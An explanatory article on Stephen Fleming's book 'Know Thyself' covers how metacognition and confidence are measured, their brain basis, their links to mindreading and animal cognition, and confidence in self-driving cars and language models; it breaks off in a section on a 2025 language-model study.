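# Stephen Fleming's "Know Thyself: The Science of Self-Awareness" (2021)

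## The book and what it means by self-awareness

*Know Thyself* (2021), by Stephen Fleming, is a popular science book about metacognition, which means monitoring, judging and steering one's own perception, memory, thinking and action. Fleming is a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London (UCL). Basic Books published the American edition on 27 April 2021 with the subtitle "The Science of Self-Awareness". John Murray published the British edition two days later with the subtitle "The New Science of Self-Awareness". Both hardbacks have 304 pages.

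When the book came out, Fleming held a research fellowship from the Wellcome Trust and the Royal Society in UCL's department of experimental psychology. He also led the Metacognition Group at the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging, where his students and postdocs study how the brain comes to know about its own workings. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, now lists him as a professor of cognitive neuroscience. The book draws on his group's studies as well as other people's, so he has a stake in the approach it describes.

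Basic Books, Fleming's American publisher, aimed the book at general readers. Its description opened with the question "Are you sure?", as people might hear it in a courtroom, a doctor's office, a game show or an exam, and grouped the book with *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and *Predictably Irrational*, two bestsellers on human judgement. John Murray, the British publisher, promised that developing metacognition would help readers make better decisions and lead more effectively. Fleming promised less in *Self-awareness is what makes us human*, an excerpt that Big Think ran shortly before publication, where he disclaims "pithy advice" and offers a guide to the building blocks of self-awareness. He compares giving advice without that grounding to telling drivers to do their own repairs when they have no idea what happens under the bonnet.

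In the first half of the book, Fleming explains how brains monitor themselves. In the second half, he applies the findings to schools, courtrooms, politics and group decisions, and near the end to machines.

The title comes from the inscription at the Temple of Delphi. Fleming also discusses Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Critias proposes that self-awareness is the essence of a life well lived, and Socrates describes it as the ability to examine what one knows and does not know. Later in the dialogue, Socrates doubts whether there can be a knowledge of knowledge, since nobody has found a kind of sight that sees only sight and no colours.

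The nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte raised a similar doubt, which Fleming sets out to answer. Comte argued that introspection is impossible because the same organ would have to be both the observer and the thing observed. Fleming denies that the two are the same, since the brain's billions of neurons form regions with specialised jobs, and some of these could keep track of others. John Stuart Mill had anticipated this idea in an 1865 reply to Comte. The answer removes the objection in principle, but it does not show that any brain monitors itself well, because one part can track another inaccurately.

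Fleming's thesis is that self-awareness is a set of processes by which people track what they perceive, think and do. People register how uncertain they are, notice slips in their actions and maintain a picture of their skills and failings. Because they can be wrong about themselves, researchers can measure self-awareness by comparing what people believe about their performance with the performance itself.

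### What counts as metacognition

Fleming's plainest example, from an interview about the book (UX Podcast's *Metacognition*), is a student revising for an exam who realises that she does not yet know enough. This is a judgement about her own memory, and it leads her to keep studying. Such judgements can concern a moment, as when someone remembers an errand he should have run that morning, or a span of years, as when someone begins to suspect that his eyesight is going and that he needs new glasses. Failures of this judgement can cause practical harm, for example when a person with dementia does not know that her memory is failing and may go on driving.

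In the same interview, Fleming distinguishes how much people think about themselves from how useful that thinking is. People with depression and some forms of anxiety often ruminate, which he thinks relies on similar psychological processes, but metacognition helps when people check on themselves as needed and then change course.

Self-awareness is also distinct from intelligence. In a book talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *It's not easy being your brain*, Fleming said that a highly intelligent person may have little idea how well they are doing at a particular task. Intelligence and metacognition may still be connected, but one cannot be inferred from the other.

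Other researchers have used "self-awareness" to mean the ability to recognise one's own body, which psychologists have long tested in animals with a mirror. IAI's *You are not the person you see in the mirror* lists chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and, on recent evidence, a small fish called the cleaner wrasse among the animals that can do this. An animal could learn that the body in the mirror is its own without being able to estimate whether its memory of where it hid some food is right, and an animal that failed the test might still be able to make such an estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an animal is self-aware in Fleming's sense.

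Self-awareness is hardest to distinguish from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experience, so that there is something it is like to be the creature or system. Fleming came to metacognition through the study of consciousness. As a student at Oxford, he worked with the psychologist Paul Azzopardi on blindsight, a condition in which people with certain kinds of brain damage are subjectively blind but can still use visual information to perform tasks. In a later interview, BrainFacts' *Brain, Think on Thyself*, he describes the condition as a dissociation between conscious experience and actual function. Blindsight shows that performance can survive without reported experience, but not that metacognition can survive without experience, since a person who reports seeing nothing may well also report that she is only guessing.

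CIFAR lists metacognition (what people think or know about their own minds) and consciousness (changing subjective experience) as separate interests of Fleming's, and says he is pursuing the hypothesis that the two are intimately linked. A finding that some creature or system tracks its own errors is therefore evidence of metacognition, but whether it is also evidence of experience depends on that hypothesis.

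Metacognition is also closely related to mindreading, which in psychology means working out what other people think, want or feel. Fleming says self-awareness helps people to answer both "How does this seem to me?" and "How will this seem to someone else?" A teacher, for example, has to judge both what she knows and what her pupils do not.

### The autopilot and the pilot

Much of people's self-monitoring is implicit metacognition, which runs automatically and without their awareness. Explicit metacognition is self-monitoring that a person is aware of and can report to others. Fleming describes it in Literary Hub's *How the Science of Self-Awareness Gives New Purpose to Writing Novels* as thinking about ourselves in a conscious way.

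Fleming compares implicit self-awareness to an autopilot that constantly makes small corrections and, he told UX Podcast, "keeps our mental planes flying straight and level". The pilot steps in when something needs attention, and the person becomes aware of having made an error.

Fleming's favourite illustration is an escalator. On his way to work by London Underground, he steps onto a series of moving escalators, and each time his body quickly adjusts its posture to keep him from falling. After years of practice, the sight of an escalator is enough to trigger these adjustments. When an escalator has broken down, his body still prepares the usual correction, and he stumbles because there is no movement to correct for. His three-year-old son, who had not yet learned the adjustment, stumbled instead when the escalator was moving.

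That one step involves both implicit and explicit metacognition. Fleming can see that the escalator is standing still, but this conscious knowledge does not stop the correction. He has also stumbled often enough to expect to stumble, and this conscious prediction about his own body is explicit metacognition about a failure of implicit metacognition.

The comparison with an aircraft fits less well here, because people have less choice about when to monitor themselves consciously than a pilot has about when to take the controls or hand them back. Conscious self-monitoring can hamper highly skilled athletes and musicians. When the neuroscientist Elizabeth Phelps asked at the Harvard talk whether one can turn it off, Fleming answered that this is "really hard to do voluntarily", the Harvard Gazette reported.

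Some psychologists reserve the word "metacognition" for conscious reflection and would not apply it to the automatic corrections. Fleming told UX Podcast that he regards this as a semantic debate. That is true of the escalator example, but the choice of words matters more when the question is who has metacognition. Fleming said at Harvard that researchers have measured a low-level form in six-month-old infants, while children under three or four are notoriously bad at knowing whether they know an answer. Basic Books wrote in 2021 that neither other animals nor the artificial intelligence of the day had metacognition "in its most rarefied forms". These statements can all be true, but only if each is about a stated kind of metacognition.

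### Confidence, and how to tell whether it is any good

Researchers mostly measure explicit metacognition by asking people how sure they are. Confidence here means a person's or system's estimate of the chance that its own answer or decision is right. In a typical experiment, as Fleming describes it in BrainFacts, people first answer a question about the world, such as whether a striped pattern tilts left or right. They then say how confident they are that their answer is right.

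A researcher can learn almost nothing about someone's self-awareness from a single answer and confidence rating, because a person who is sure and right may have been lucky on both counts. Fleming writes in slides for a lecture at CERN that researchers have to collect many judgements over time and look for a statistical association between how people perform and how they rate their performance.

With many judgements from the same person, researchers can separate several things that everyday talk of "knowing oneself" treats as one. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to be more or less confident, regardless of accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated person says they are 80 per cent confident,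 they are right about 80 per cent of the time.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions, and after each answer they say "sure" or "unsure".

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in all | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Answers marked "sure" | 60 | 60 |
| Right when sure | 54 of 60 (90%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Right when unsure | 16 of 40 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

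Ana and Ben are each right 70 per cent of the time, and they have the same bias, since each says "sure" 60 times. An examiner who saw only these totals could not tell them apart. But Ana is right 90 per cent of the time when she says "sure" and 40 per cent when she says "unsure", while Ben is right 70 per cent of the time in both cases. A listener can therefore use Ana's confidence, but not Ben's, to judge how likely an answer is to be right.

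The method in Fleming's slides uses the same numbers to calculate how often each person is sure when right and how often when wrong. Ana is sure on 54 of her 70 right answers (77 per cent) and on 6 of her 30 wrong ones (20 per cent). Ben is sure on 60 per cent of each. Plotting the first rate against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is a score for sensitivity. The score equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Ana scores about 0.79. Ben scores 0.5, the same as he would average by tossing a coin to choose between "sure" and "unsure".

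The difference affects their scores when they can leave questions blank. Suppose the exam gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. If Ana and Ben answer everything, both score 40. If Ana leaves blank the questions she is unsure of, she loses 16 right answers but avoids 24 wrong ones, so her score rises to 48. If Ben does the same, he loses 28 right answers and avoids only 12 wrong ones, so his score drops to 24.

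Measuring calibration requires numbers instead of the words Ana and Ben used. If Ana's "sure" meant 90 per cent and her "unsure" meant 40, she would be perfectly calibrated. Ben would be too if he put 70 per cent on every answer, even though he would still have no idea which of his answers were wrong. If Ana said 99 and 80 per cent instead, she would be overconfident and so poorly calibrated, but her sensitivity would not change.

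Fleming draws on this independence in a hypothesis from the book, which he described to BrainFacts. He suggests that slight overconfidence combined with good sensitivity can be powerful, because people who seem decisive tend to do well socially and someone with good sensitivity will still notice when they are really wrong. The same distinction helps researchers describe underconfidence. In the interview, Fleming says that people with symptoms of anxiety and depression often feel generally underconfident without necessarily doing any worse at the tasks.

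The example gives Ana and Ben the same accuracy, but real people differ, and easier questions tend to make anyone's confidence look more discerning. One remedy in Fleming's slides comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. Researchers compute d′ (d-prime), which measures how well a person tells two stimuli apart. They then compute meta-d′, the value of d′ that would explain the person's confidence ratings if those ratings were based on all the information behind the decisions. If meta-d′ is lower than d′, the ratings were based on only some of that information.

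## How the brain monitors its own performance

Fleming's account of self-monitoring begins with perception. The brain receives information about the outside world only through noisy signals from the senses, so it has to work out what is there and how far to trust each signal. According to the Harvard Gazette, Fleming explained at the Harvard talk that ventriloquism works because the brain treats vision as more reliable than hearing, so the sight of a talking dummy outweighs the sound of the performer's mumbling.

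Even the neurons that respond to a stimulus carry information about uncertainty. When someone judges the tilt of a line, neurons tuned to different tilts fire to different extents, and conflicting activity among them means the tilt is unclear. Fleming told BrainFacts that such conflict affects how confident people say they are. The brain therefore already has some of the information it needs to judge whether it might be wrong, though nothing at this level resembles self-reflection.

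### From automatic corrections to noticed errors

People correct many of their movements without knowing it. In a 1998 experiment, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to move a hand in a straight line while the hand was hidden from view. A screen showed the hand's path, but the experimenters secretly bent the displayed line to one side. Participants steered the other way to straighten it and were largely unaware that they had. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020), which Fleming co-wrote, treats this kind of correction as monitoring that stays within the loop between perception and action.

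Skilled typists monitor themselves both implicitly and explicitly. After hitting a wrong key, they automatically type the next one slightly more slowly, and they can also report the mistake. Heyes and colleagues note that different factors affect the slowing and the report, which suggests that the report does not just reflect the automatic process.

Scalp recordings also show the error-related negativity, a change in electrical activity around the moment a person makes a wrong response. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. For years, separate groups of researchers studied error signals and confidence. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argued that the two share common principles, in particular that both depend on processing that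 continues after the decision. Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung later supported this argument by finding that the brain activity that marked errors also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is involved in another kind of error signal. Fleming told UX Podcast that its reputation as the "reward chemical" is too simple. When someone expects little from a new coffee shop and gets excellent coffee, they have a positive prediction error, and their dopamine neurons respond. After several visits they expect coffee this good, so the extra response disappears. A bad cup would then make the neurons respond less than usual. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found this pattern by recording from dopamine neurons.

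Similar signals can follow an animal's own mistakes. When researchers played sounds that made a songbird's own song seem to contain an error, the bird's dopamine activity dropped. Fleming thinks internal prediction errors also guide people through long tasks without feedback, as when a writer realises a few paragraphs into a paper that it is rubbish. The songbird experiment shows that a dopamine signal can track a practised performance, but extending this to a writer's judgement of an argument is speculative.

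At a higher level, parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, signal confidence regardless of which sense the information came from. Fleming told BrainFacts that this stage continues automatically after a decision and takes in information the person didn't have when choosing. When people report their confidence or use it to control their behaviour, they also engage the frontopolar cortex, the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex, which is especially well developed in humans.

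In *Brains make the difference*, an abridged passage from the book, Fleming connects human self-awareness with the number of neurons in the brain. Primate brains are unusually densely packed with neurons, so a chimpanzee has about twice as many as a cow with a brain of similar weight, and humans have the largest primate brain. Humans also have large areas of association cortex, which is neither clearly sensory nor clearly motor. Fleming suggests that this leaves more processing power for functions such as self-awareness, but adds that nobody yet knows what the neuron count means for it.

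### Isolating metacognition in the laboratory

To study metacognition separately from skill, researchers need participants to perform about equally well. They often use a staircase, a rule that adjusts the difficulty based on each participant's answers. In one version, participants see two circles of dots and choose the one with more. After two right answers in a row, the difference between the circles shrinks by one dot, and after a wrong answer it grows by one. People with sharper eyesight get harder comparisons, so everyone gets a similar share right. After each choice, participants rate their confidence, for example from 1 to 6.

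Researchers then compare d′, which they calculate from the choices, with meta-d′, which they calculate from the confidence ratings. If the task is to say whether a pattern tilts left or right, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of left-tilting patterns that the person calls "left" and F is the share of right-tilting patterns that the person also calls "left". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone with H = 0.70 and F = 0.30 has a d′ of about 1.05.

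For meta-d′, researchers count how often each rating goes with right and with wrong answers. They then find the d′ with which an ideal observer, one that wastes no information, would produce that pattern. Suppose the ratings in the example match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.50. The person's metacognitive efficiency is then

meta-d′ / d′ = 0.50 / 1.05 ≈ 0.48

A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the choices would allow, and this person's ratings fall well short of that. The division lets researchers compare people who differ in skill, and the method also separates sensitivity from bias.

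The ratio requires a task with right answers, which many everyday choices lack. A diner who picks soup over salad may doubt the choice, but a researcher has no correct answer to score that doubt against. Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in choices that depend on what a person values, in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*.

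### Confidence as an inference about one's own choice

The simplest theory of confidence has trouble explaining how a person can press "left" and immediately think "no, right". In this theory, a single internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. If the signal favours right, the person presses right. She can be unsure, but she can never think the other answer is more likely, so her confidence cannot fall below 50 per cent.

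Fleming and Daw's model has two signals. Suppose that a stimulus moves in a direction d, either left or right. The signal X_act determines the person's action a, which is "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. A separate signal, X_conf, informs her confidence. Both come from the same stimulus, but each has its own amount of noise, and the correlation ρ (rho) describes how closely they vary together. Confidence is then the probability that the action matched the world:

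confidence = P(a = d | X_conf, a, Σ)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ stands for what the person believes about the noise in the two signals and their correlation. She has no direct access to X_act, but she knows which action it produced and can use that action as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities,

P(d | X_conf, a, Σ) ∝ P(d | X_conf, Σ) × P(a | X_conf, d, Σ)

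For each direction, she weighs how likely it is given X_conf against how likely she would have been to act as she did if it were the true direction.

As an invented example, suppose she normally answers correctly 84 per cent of the time and the noise in the two signals is independent. She presses "left". The press alone favours left by 84 to 16, or about 5 to 1, but X_conf favours right by 20 to 1. Together they favour right by nearly 4 to 1, so her confidence in her press is only about 21 per cent, and she realises she has probably made a mistake. If X_conf had favoured neither direction, she would have been 84 per cent confident, because she knows she is usually right.

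The correlation between the signals, ρ, matters as much as their quality. If ρ is close to 1 and the signals are equally noisy, they go wrong together and the person never notices her errors. If they are only loosely related and X_conf is accurate, her confidence can contain information that her choices lacked, and meta-d′ can exceed d′. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, who developed meta-d′, suggested that ratios of meta-d′ to d′ above 1 could be artefacts of estimation. Fleming and Daw, who report seeing such ratios routinely, argue that they can be genuine. They also explain that people can be over- or underconfident when they misjudge how noisy their own signals are.

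A simpler model can also explain how people notice their errors. If evidence keeps arriving after a person responds, even a single signal can change direction and reveal the mistake. But Fleming and Daw's model also predicts that making a choice will itself change the person's confidence, because the choice is a clue to the hidden signal behind it.

An experiment by Marta Siedlecka and colleagues gave this prediction some support. Participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when they made them after deciding than when they made them after seeing the word but before deciding. Fleming and Daw learned of the data only after they had developed their simulations, so they had not fitted the model to the result. But participants who rated their confidence after deciding also had more time to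 think, which could account for some of the difference. Fleming and Daw do not claim that people always compute confidence in this way.

### Brain structure and brain damage

In 2010 Fleming and his colleagues published a study in *Science* on whether people with better metacognition have measurably different brains. They tested 32 healthy people. In each trial, participants saw two brief displays of six striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence. A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone between 70 and 74 per cent correct. The researchers scored the confidence ratings by the area under the curve, the measure on which guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, and people who scored well in one half of the trials tended to score well in the other (a correlation of 0.69).

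The researchers then compared these scores with brain scans. People with higher scores had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Their white matter also differed in the part of the corpus callosum that connects with the prefrontal cortex. The corpus callosum is the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Grey matter in the prefrontal region was unrelated to how well people did the visual task or how confident they were overall. People with better metacognition also had less grey matter in the left temporal lobe.

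This correlation cannot show whether a larger region improves metacognition, practice at self-evaluation enlarges the region, or something else affects both. The paper did not determine whether the differences were innate or learned.

Later studies only partly support the structural finding. In *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*, Allen, Glen and colleagues (2017) used scans sensitive to the composition of brain tissue and again found a link with the prefrontal cortex, as well as one with the hippocampus, better known for its role in memory. Results from patients are mixed. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, cites a study in which people with substance use disorders had worse metacognition if they had less grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, and a study of psychosis that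 found no such link.

*Empirical examination of the replicability of associations between brain structure and psychological variables* tested links between grey matter and a wide range of psychological measures in healthy adults. Significant links were uncommon and rarely reappeared in new samples, and exploratory searches exaggerated their size. The metacognition finding may be an exception, but a single sample of 32 people is weak evidence that it is.

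Fleming has moved away from this method. In 2026 he told BrainFacts that researchers had realised that looking for differences between people's brains "is limited". They now mostly study how brain activity changes with confidence from trial to trial within the same person. This rules out stable differences between people, such as brain size, as an explanation, but it still cannot show that the activity produces the confidence.

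Studies of brain damage provide better evidence about causes. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014), Fleming, Ryu and colleagues tested seven patients who had lost tissue in the anterior prefrontal cortex through surgery for tumours or epilepsy. They compared these patients with 11 who had lost tissue in the temporal lobe and 19 people without brain damage. Everyone did 200 trials each of the dot task and a memory task, in which they picked the word they had seen on a list.

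| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| Right answers, dot task | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| meta-d′/d′, dot task | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| meta-d′/d′, memory task | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

On the dot task, the patients with prefrontal damage chose between the circles as accurately as the other groups, and their average confidence was similar. But their confidence ratings distinguished right choices from wrong ones much less well. The difference was clear when they were compared with people without brain damage, but borderline when they were compared with the temporal lobe group, reaching significance on one statistical test and just missing it on another. On the memory task, their ratings were as informative as the other groups'.

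The result suggests that the damaged tissue helps people judge their own perception, because people without the damage did not show the deficit. The anterior prefrontal cortex may not do this alone, since several patients' damage extended into neighbouring areas and the connecting white matter. The brain may also use the same system to judge both perception and memory. Judging perception might be harder, so that damage to a shared system impairs those judgements first. Fleming and colleagues considered this unlikely but called for evidence of the reverse case, in which damage elsewhere impairs judgements of memory and spares judgements of perception.

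Experiments that interfere with the brain also support a prefrontal role. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which magnetic stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex made people's confidence less accurate without affecting their performance. The division between perception and memory is less certain, because Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that monkeys' judgements of their own memory depended on an upper part of the prefrontal cortex. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, linked judgements of past performance to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex and suggested that predictions of future performance may depend more on the part near the midline.

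### Knowing oneself and knowing others

Fleming and Daw's equations apply equally well to someone else's actions. An onlooker who sees the stimulus herself and watches another person press "left" can calculate in the same way whether that person was right. Fleming goes further and proposes that people know themselves partly through the same mechanisms they use for mindreading, or working out what others think.

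The proposal assumes that people infer their own mental states from cues instead of observing them directly. In an *Aeon* essay, Fleming (2021) gives the example of a speaker who notices her racing heart and concludes that she is anxious, when she may only be excited. He traces the idea to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others. Experiments on confidence support this assumption. In one that Heyes and colleagues describe, people tried to recognise faces from an earlier list. When the experimenters made the test photographs brighter, people became more confident and less accurate, presumably because they mistook an easily seen face for a familiar one.

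The proposal also assumes that inferences about oneself and about others draw on shared mental processes. This does not follow from the first assumption, because a brain could have separate systems for the two. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) defended a strong version, in which people know their own attitudes by turning their mindreading abilities on themselves. Fleming's weaker claim requires only some overlap.

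If understanding one's own mind and understanding other people's rely on overlapping processes, the two abilities should develop at around the same time. At about four, children begin to pass false-belief tests, which require them to predict that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place. Fleming writes that children also become more likely at this age to doubt themselves and recognise their own mistakes. But language and memory are improving at the same time, and either might support both abilities. Carruthers argued that evidence from child development cannot settle the debate. Fleming said at Harvard that it is still unknown whether children recognise their own minds or other people's first.

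Studies of autistic people also test whether mindreading and metacognition share a capacity, because autistic people often perform differently on mindreading tasks. In the 1980s Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith proposed that mindreading was one expression of a more basic capacity to represent mental states. If so, people who differ in mindreading should also differ in metacognition. Fleming says several recent studies have found such differences in autistic people. These findings are consistent with a shared capacity, but they could also arise because autistic and non-autistic people interpret the task or use the confidence scale differently.

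Elisa van der Plas, then a PhD student in Fleming's group, looked for the same link in more than 450 people. People who were better at following the feelings of characters in simple animations also had confidence that more closely tracked their own performance. They relied more on subtle cues, such as how long they had taken to answer.

Brain imaging also suggests a link between metacognition and mindreading. In *Thinking about thinking*, Anthony Vaccaro and Fleming pooled 47 imaging studies of metacognition, and Fleming reports a clear overlap with mindreading in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline. But a single region can contain groups of neurons that do different jobs, so the overlap does not establish that the two share a process.

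The two abilities might also be linked because metacognition helps mindreading. Emily Long, Caroline Catmur, Fleming and Geoff Bird examined this possibility in a 2025 study, which CRAE's *Metacognition facilitates theory of mind through optimal weighting of trait inferences* summarises. Someone who knows that her first impression of a stranger is unreliable can give it less weight when she predicts what he will do. Metacognition would then improve mindreading even if the brain handled them separately.

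### Animals that pass confidence tests

Some animals seem to judge their own certainty but show little sign of mindreading, which is a problem for the strong version of the claim. *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, Fleming's 2014 article in Scientific American, describes a dolphin called Natua. The psychologist David Smith trained him to press one lever for a high sound and another for a low one. A third lever brought an easier trial. Natua learned to choose it only when the sounds were hard to tell apart, and he chose it more often the longer he hesitated.

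In another test, an animal makes a choice and then either takes a small, certain snack or bets on its choice, getting a large treat if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Macaques bet more often when they are more likely to be right, and even rats can learn a version of the test. Macaques also behave as Natua did, but capuchin monkeys do not.

An animal might produce these results without thinking about its own knowledge. Natua could have learned that certain middling sounds rarely led to a fish, and that the third lever was the better response to them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes computer simulations in which simple learning of this kind reproduced the animals' behaviour. Researchers responded by designing experiments that separate the main task from a second behaviour the animal can use to regulate its answers.

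Simple learning explains the results of brain experiments less completely. Heyes and colleagues cite studies in which switching off prefrontal areas in rodents and monkeys changed how well the animals judged their choices without changing the choices themselves. This suggests that some animals evaluate a decision separately from making it, though they may do so automatically. That counts against the idea that all metacognition is mindreading applied to oneself, but it is compatible with Fleming's claim, which concerns explicit metacognition. In *Stephen Fleming*, a Brain Science interview about the book, he suggests that explicit metacognition may be unique to humans while its building blocks are not.

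### Learning metacognition from other people

If humans share the building blocks of metacognition with other animals, something else must explain explicit metacognition. Heyes and colleagues propose that people acquire it largely through cultural learning. They accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for implicit metacognition, but argue that children learn from others how to distinguish feelings of uncertainty from feelings such as fear, interpret them, and express them in ways other people understand.

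The evidence is strongest for learning what the feelings mean. People usually judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to read. But when experimenters make false statements easy to read and true ones hard, participants learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Training studies in schools also suggest that teachers can improve pupils' metacognition. Learning to express confidence is the least surprising part of the proposal, since people plainly learn from others how much confidence a word like "sure" conveys.

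Heyes and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that useful metacognitive habits spread through a culture because they help the groups that have them. They acknowledged in 2020 that this claim had less evidence behind it. Researchers had found cultural differences in bias: students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand expressed more confidence than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on sensitivity, and no twin study had measured how far genes affect it. Fleming said at Harvard in 2022 that a preliminary study with colleagues in China had found better metacognition there than in Britain. The proposal predicts this kind of difference, but the two countries differ in many ways besides how people learn to judge themselves.

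## Could a machine be self-aware?

If confidence is a calculation of the kind Fleming and Daw describe, a machine could perform it too. Fleming made a similar point in his 2014 article for Scientific American. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson calculated confidence ratings for its answers and used them to determine whether to buzz in. It calculated a rating faster than the champions could tell whether they knew the answer, and Fleming thinks this gave it the edge it needed.

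*Know Thyself* argues that self-monitoring is computation, so machines can have some of it. Human self-awareness also includes an explicit model of oneself, which a person can put into words and share. Machines in 2021 lacked such a model.

Watson is evidence for the claim about computation, but only for implicit metacognition, because its rating was useful without amounting to a picture of Watson itself. The claim about the machines of 2021 could become outdated, and the argument doesn't imply that a machine could never be self-aware. In November 2022, Fleming told UX Podcast that there might one day be a self-aware robot.

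In the same interview, Fleming said he thought people coped better than the AI systems of the time when feedback was scarce. Many AI systems learn from prediction errors, much like those Wolfram Schultz found in dopamine neurons. The result of a chess game comes only at the end, so a chess program has to work backwards to give each earlier move a value. Fleming thinks metacognition does something similar for people during long tasks.

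### Two routes and a self-driving car

Fleming suggests two ways to deal with machines that are clever but lack self-awareness. Engineers could build metacognition into them, or they could design machines that show their uncertainty, so that the people using them keep their own self-awareness and autonomy.

Each route has a risk. If a machine checks its own work, people need to check it less, and they may then lose the habit of judging for themselves or lose control of the decisions. A person still decides when the machine only displays its uncertainty, but a misleading display could be worse than none, because people are less careful when a machine shows high confidence.

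In the book, Fleming describes a self-driving car whose dashboard glows in different colours according to the car's confidence, so that the driver can take over when confidence is low, according to a reader's review on Goodreads. Discussing the book at Harvard, he said that robots tend to be overconfident in new situations, the Harvard Gazette reported. He gave UX Podcast the example of a car entering a neighbourhood where it has never driven. The software may confidently misclassify what is in front of the car and keep driving. Fleming wants the car to recognise that it does not know what is going on, and then either stop or hand control back to the driver.

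Fleming's group was working on this with the Oxford Robotics Institute. He said they were aiming for a "minimal" form of metacognition, an implicit estimate of confidence, not a self-aware robot.

To be useful, the dashboard light would have to come on more often when the car has misread a junction. In an invented example, a car passes through 1,000 junctions, misreads 20 and shows an amber light at 50. If its confidence has good sensitivity, the light might come on at 16 of the 20 misread junctions. If a second car misreads as many junctions but shows its 50 lights at random, it will catch about one. Both cars give 50 warnings, so a driver could not tell which to trust by counting them.

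The warning light could also fail in the new neighbourhood. If engineers set its threshold using familiar streets, the car might misread 100 junctions elsewhere and show amber at only 50. Even an accurate warning would help little if the driver needed several seconds to look up and take the wheel.

Fleming also hopes that machines which admit doubt will earn more trust. People are more likely to believe someone's answers if that person sometimes says "I don't know". In November 2022 he said his group did not yet have much data on whether the same is true of machines.

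### What a chatbot's "I'm not sure" could mean

Chatbots make the question harder because they can talk about themselves. They run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating the probability of each possible next token. The models learn these probabilities from vast amounts of human writing, in which many people say "I'm not sure". A chatbot could therefore produce the phrase without checking anything about itself.

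Four different things could lie behind it:

| What the chatbot might have | What "I'm not sure" would reflect | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Its actual chance of being right | Of the answers it rates at 60 per cent, about 60 per cent are right |
| Monitoring of its own states | An internal signal about how well it is doing | Changing the signal, but not the question or answer, changes what it reports |
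| An explicit self-model | A lasting picture of its strengths and weaknesses | It predicts its failures on new tasks better than an outsider with the same information |
| Phenomenal consciousness | A feeling of doubt | Nobody has an agreed test |

Calibration alone is weak evidence that the chatbot has access to itself. Like Ben in the earlier example, it could be calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It could also learn that questions about obscure prizes are hard and hedge whenever one comes up, just as the dolphin Natua might have learned that middling sounds rarely led to a fish. Its doubts would then separate right answers from wrong ones, even though it would be responding only to the question.

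Researchers can test whether a language model's stated confidence depends on its internal activity by altering that activity, keeping the question and answer the same, and seeing whether the stated confidence changes. Even if it does, the model may have learned the words it uses from people, but according to Heyes and colleagues, children also learn from others how to express uncertainty.

### Confidence inside language models

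Fleming and researchers at Google tested how a language model's confidence affects whether it changes its answer (Kumaran et al., 2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent, and then asked again. For the second answer, the researchers either left the first one visible or replaced it with "xx". The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

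The researchers took confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, not from anything it wrote about itself. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, scoring 0.88 on the scale where guessing gives 0.5. But they were too extreme, so the researchers softened them with a standard correction:

confidence in answer i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

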